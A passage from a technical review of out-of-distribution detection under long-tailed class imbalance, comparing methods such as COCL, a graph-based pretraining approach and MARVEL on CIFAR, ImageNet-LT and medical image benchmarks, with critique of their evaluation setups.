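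CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so when a network trains on CIFAR10-LT and the test outliers come from CIFAR-100, the auxiliary and test outliers come from the same collection. The individual images may differ, but they share a resolution, a collection method and many subjects. This should make CIFAR outliers easier to detect than outliers from an unrelated source, although in practice they are among the hardest to detect.

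### Near outliers

The methods have improved little on near outliers, which is hard to see in averages over the six SC-OOD sets. The table gives AUROC for a far set (SVHN) and a near set (the CIFAR set that the network did not train on). All five methods use auxiliary outliers.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT against SVHN | CIFAR10-LT against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR100-LT against SVHN | CIFAR100-LT against CIFAR-10 |
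|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.10 | 83.40 | 77.61 | 62.23 |
| PASCL | 96.63 | 84.43 | 80.19 | 62.33 |
| Balanced energy | 97.74 | 85.20 | 88.66 | 59.40 |
| EAT | 97.92 | 85.93 | 83.11 | 61.62 |
| COCL | 96.98 | 86.63 | 89.20 | 62.05 |

For networks trained on CIFAR100-LT, COCL scores nearly 12 points higher than outlier exposure on images of house numbers but slightly lower on CIFAR-10 images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, COCL also accepts 93.88% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95% for random guessing.

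Miao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets. A CIFAR100-LT network has to accept pickup trucks and buses but reject CIFAR-10's trucks and automobiles, and it may have been trained on only a few images of some of the classes it should accept. The reverse task is easier because a network trained on CIFAR10-LT needs to recognise only ten broad classes, and most CIFAR-100 images show something else, such as plants, furniture or people.

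Frequency corrections can do little here, because a CIFAR-10 truck may closely resemble a familiar class, whether that class is frequent or rare. Near outliers are not always this hard to detect, since PASCL scores 88.26 on ImageNet-100-LT, where the outliers are also related classes. The network in that test takes larger images and has an accuracy of 66.30%, compared with 50.88% on CIFAR100-LT, so it can probably tell similar objects apart more reliably.

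### Pretrained features

Pretraining is another way to make up for the shortage of tail images. A network first learns features from a large dataset and then adapts them to the long-tailed one. Udayangani and colleagues combine this with a graph that connects similar images:

1. They start from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet at the resolution of CIFAR images.
2. They train it further on the familiar images and auxiliary outliers, so that the batch normalisation layers match the new data. They call this step Gaussianization.
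3. They compute a feature vector for every training image and connect each image to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
4. They train a three-layer graph network on the result with the outlier exposure loss, and use MSP as the score.

Each graph layer mixes the features of connected images. If every image has the same number of neighbours, the layer averages each image's feature vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the average by learned weights and applies a non-linear function. The features of tail images can then include information from similar images, which partly makes up for the small number of tail images.

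The ablation gives AUROC over the SC-OOD sets and the accuracy on the half of the classes with the fewest images.

| Version | CIFAR10-LT AUROC / tail accuracy | CIFAR100-LT AUROC / tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no pretraining | 89.77 / 62.80% | 72.91 / 18.04% |
| Graph, no pretraining | 84.25 / 56.62% | 73.93 / 23.82% |
| Pretraining | 91.37 / 59.76% | 72.17 / 25.84% |
| Pretraining and Gaussianization | 92.59 / 66.28% | 78.01 / 33.38% |
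| Pretraining and graph | 96.33 / 83.22% | 81.40 / 39.51% |
| All three | 97.43 / 88.76% | 85.09 / 51.17% |

Pretraining alone does little to improve detection, and the graph alone makes it worse on CIFAR10-LT. Using them together produces the large gains, because the graph helps only if the initial features place similar images near each other. The full method also improves detection of near outliers, with networks trained on CIFAR100-LT reaching an AUROC of 75.08 when CIFAR-10 images are the outliers, about 13 points above the other methods.

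However, the method has an advantage in testing that it may not have in use. Udayangani and colleagues build a new graph from all the test images, both familiar images and outliers, so each image's score depends on the others in the test. Suppose an outlier would get a familiarity value of 0.6 on its own, but its four neighbours are outliers from the same dataset with values of 0.2. Simple averaging lowers its value to 0.28. In a test with thousands of house-number images as outliers, each outlier has many such neighbours. In use, a system may receive a single outlier and have only familiar images to connect it to. Averaging could then make the outlier look more familiar.

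A simpler baseline may better show what pretraining contributes. Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network with auxiliary outliers and scored it with MSP, without a graph. It reached 94.10 on CIFAR10-LT and 79.04 on CIFAR100-LT, slightly above the 93.28 and 78.25 published for COCL. Its accuracy on CIFAR100-LT was 56.02%, compared with 46.41% for COCL. Starting from pretrained features thus achieves about as much as training from scratch with COCL's specialised losses and calibration, but it requires a large additional dataset.

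That dataset also makes the test less strict. Tiny ImageNet takes its 200 classes from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet was probably trained on the kinds of objects that serve as outliers. For ImageNet-LT, Udayangani and colleagues use DINO, a method that learns features without labels. The public DINO ResNet50 was trained on the full ImageNet training set, which includes the tail images that ImageNet-LT leaves out. Udayangani and colleagues say they chose pretrained networks to avoid leakage between datasets, but if they used the public network, its features did not come from long-tailed data.

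The graph method's lead on ImageNet-LT is uncertain. Its AUROC of 74.76 is almost 5 points above the 69.93 that Udayangani and colleagues list for COCL, but less than 1 point above Liu and colleagues' rerun of COCL. COCL with ImOOD scores higher, at 75.84, without using pretrained features.

The graph also gives some evidence about the cause of the errors. On CIFAR100-LT, Udayangani and colleagues found that most outliers were connected to tail images. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that tail classes and outliers overlap in feature space. Udayangani and colleagues' network, however, did not learn all its features from the imbalanced set.

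### Medical images

*MARVEL*, from July 2026, tests detection on retinal photographs, skin lesions and microscope images of colorectal tissue. The images are real, but the imbalance is still artificial because the researchers reshaped each training set to an imbalance ratio of 50. The retinal set has only 846 training images in 16 classes.

The method uses a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and feeds its features to four output layers. Three of them classify the image, each with an extra outlier class, and the fourth only separates familiar images from outliers. The detection score is the average of the fourth layer's outlier probability and the mean outlier-class probability of the other three.

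The three classifiers train with logit adjustment at strengths $\tau$ of 0, 1 and 2. At 0 the classifier keeps its preference for head classes, at 1 it corrects for the class prior, and at 2 it favours tail classes. Each logit is the logarithm of PATT's $M_j(x)$ at a temperature of 1, although the researchers present the form of the classifier as new. With $\tau = 1$, the loss on the familiar classes also matches the form of PATT's. The main differences from PATT are the three strengths of correction and the separate outlier detector.

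The separate detector contributes the most. Without it, average AUROC falls by 9 to 11 points on the three datasets. Replacing an ordinary von Mises-Fisher classifier with the new one adds 8.4 points on retinal images and 4.3 on skin lesions, but only 0.2 on colorectal tissue.

The researchers compare MARVEL with outlier exposure, PASCL, EAT, PATT and COCL, which they also retrained. The table gives the best AUROC among these five methods, followed by MARVEL's, for three of the five kinds of test.

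| Test images | Retina | Skin | Colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes withheld from training | 58.67 → 59.85 | 53.35 → 54.04 | 62.49 → 69.18 |
| Corrupted familiar images | 87.51 → 95.75 | 91.50 → 96.39 | 81.87 → 94.77 |
| Everyday photographs | 100.00 → 100.00 | 100.00 → 100.00 | 99.98 → 99.86 |

MARVEL's highest average AUROC comes mostly from tests that are easier than detecting new classes. Its auxiliary outliers are ordinary photographs from ImageNet, so it unsurprisingly recognises other everyday photographs. Corrupted images of a familiar disease still belong to a familiar class, so they are not outliers in the usual sense, although a clinic may have good reason to reject them.

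MARVEL is only slightly better than chance at detecting withheld classes of retinal and skin images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 91% of images from withheld retinal classes and 95% from withheld skin classes. The skin result may contain an error, since the published class list names melanoma as both familiar and withheld. Squamous cell carcinoma is in the original dataset but in neither group, so the second melanoma entry is probably a mistake for it. If melanomas were in both groups, no detector could separate the familiar ones from the withheld ones.

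The reported improvements in FPR95 also depend on the baseline. On colorectal tissue, the 36.90-point reduction, to 36.49%, is relative to EAT, which has the second-best average AUROC but an FPR95 of 73.39%. The reduction is 15.56 points relative to COCL, which has an FPR95 of 52.05%.

Auxiliary outliers of the same kind as the training images could help with detecting new classes. Roy and colleagues used rare skin conditions as outliers and reached an AUROC of 79.4, compared with MARVEL's 54.04 on withheld skin classes. But their MSP baseline reached 72.1 without any outliers, so most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the data and the choice of withheld conditions. Training MARVEL with rare skin conditions as outliers, instead of ImageNet photographs, would test how much the choice of outliers matters.
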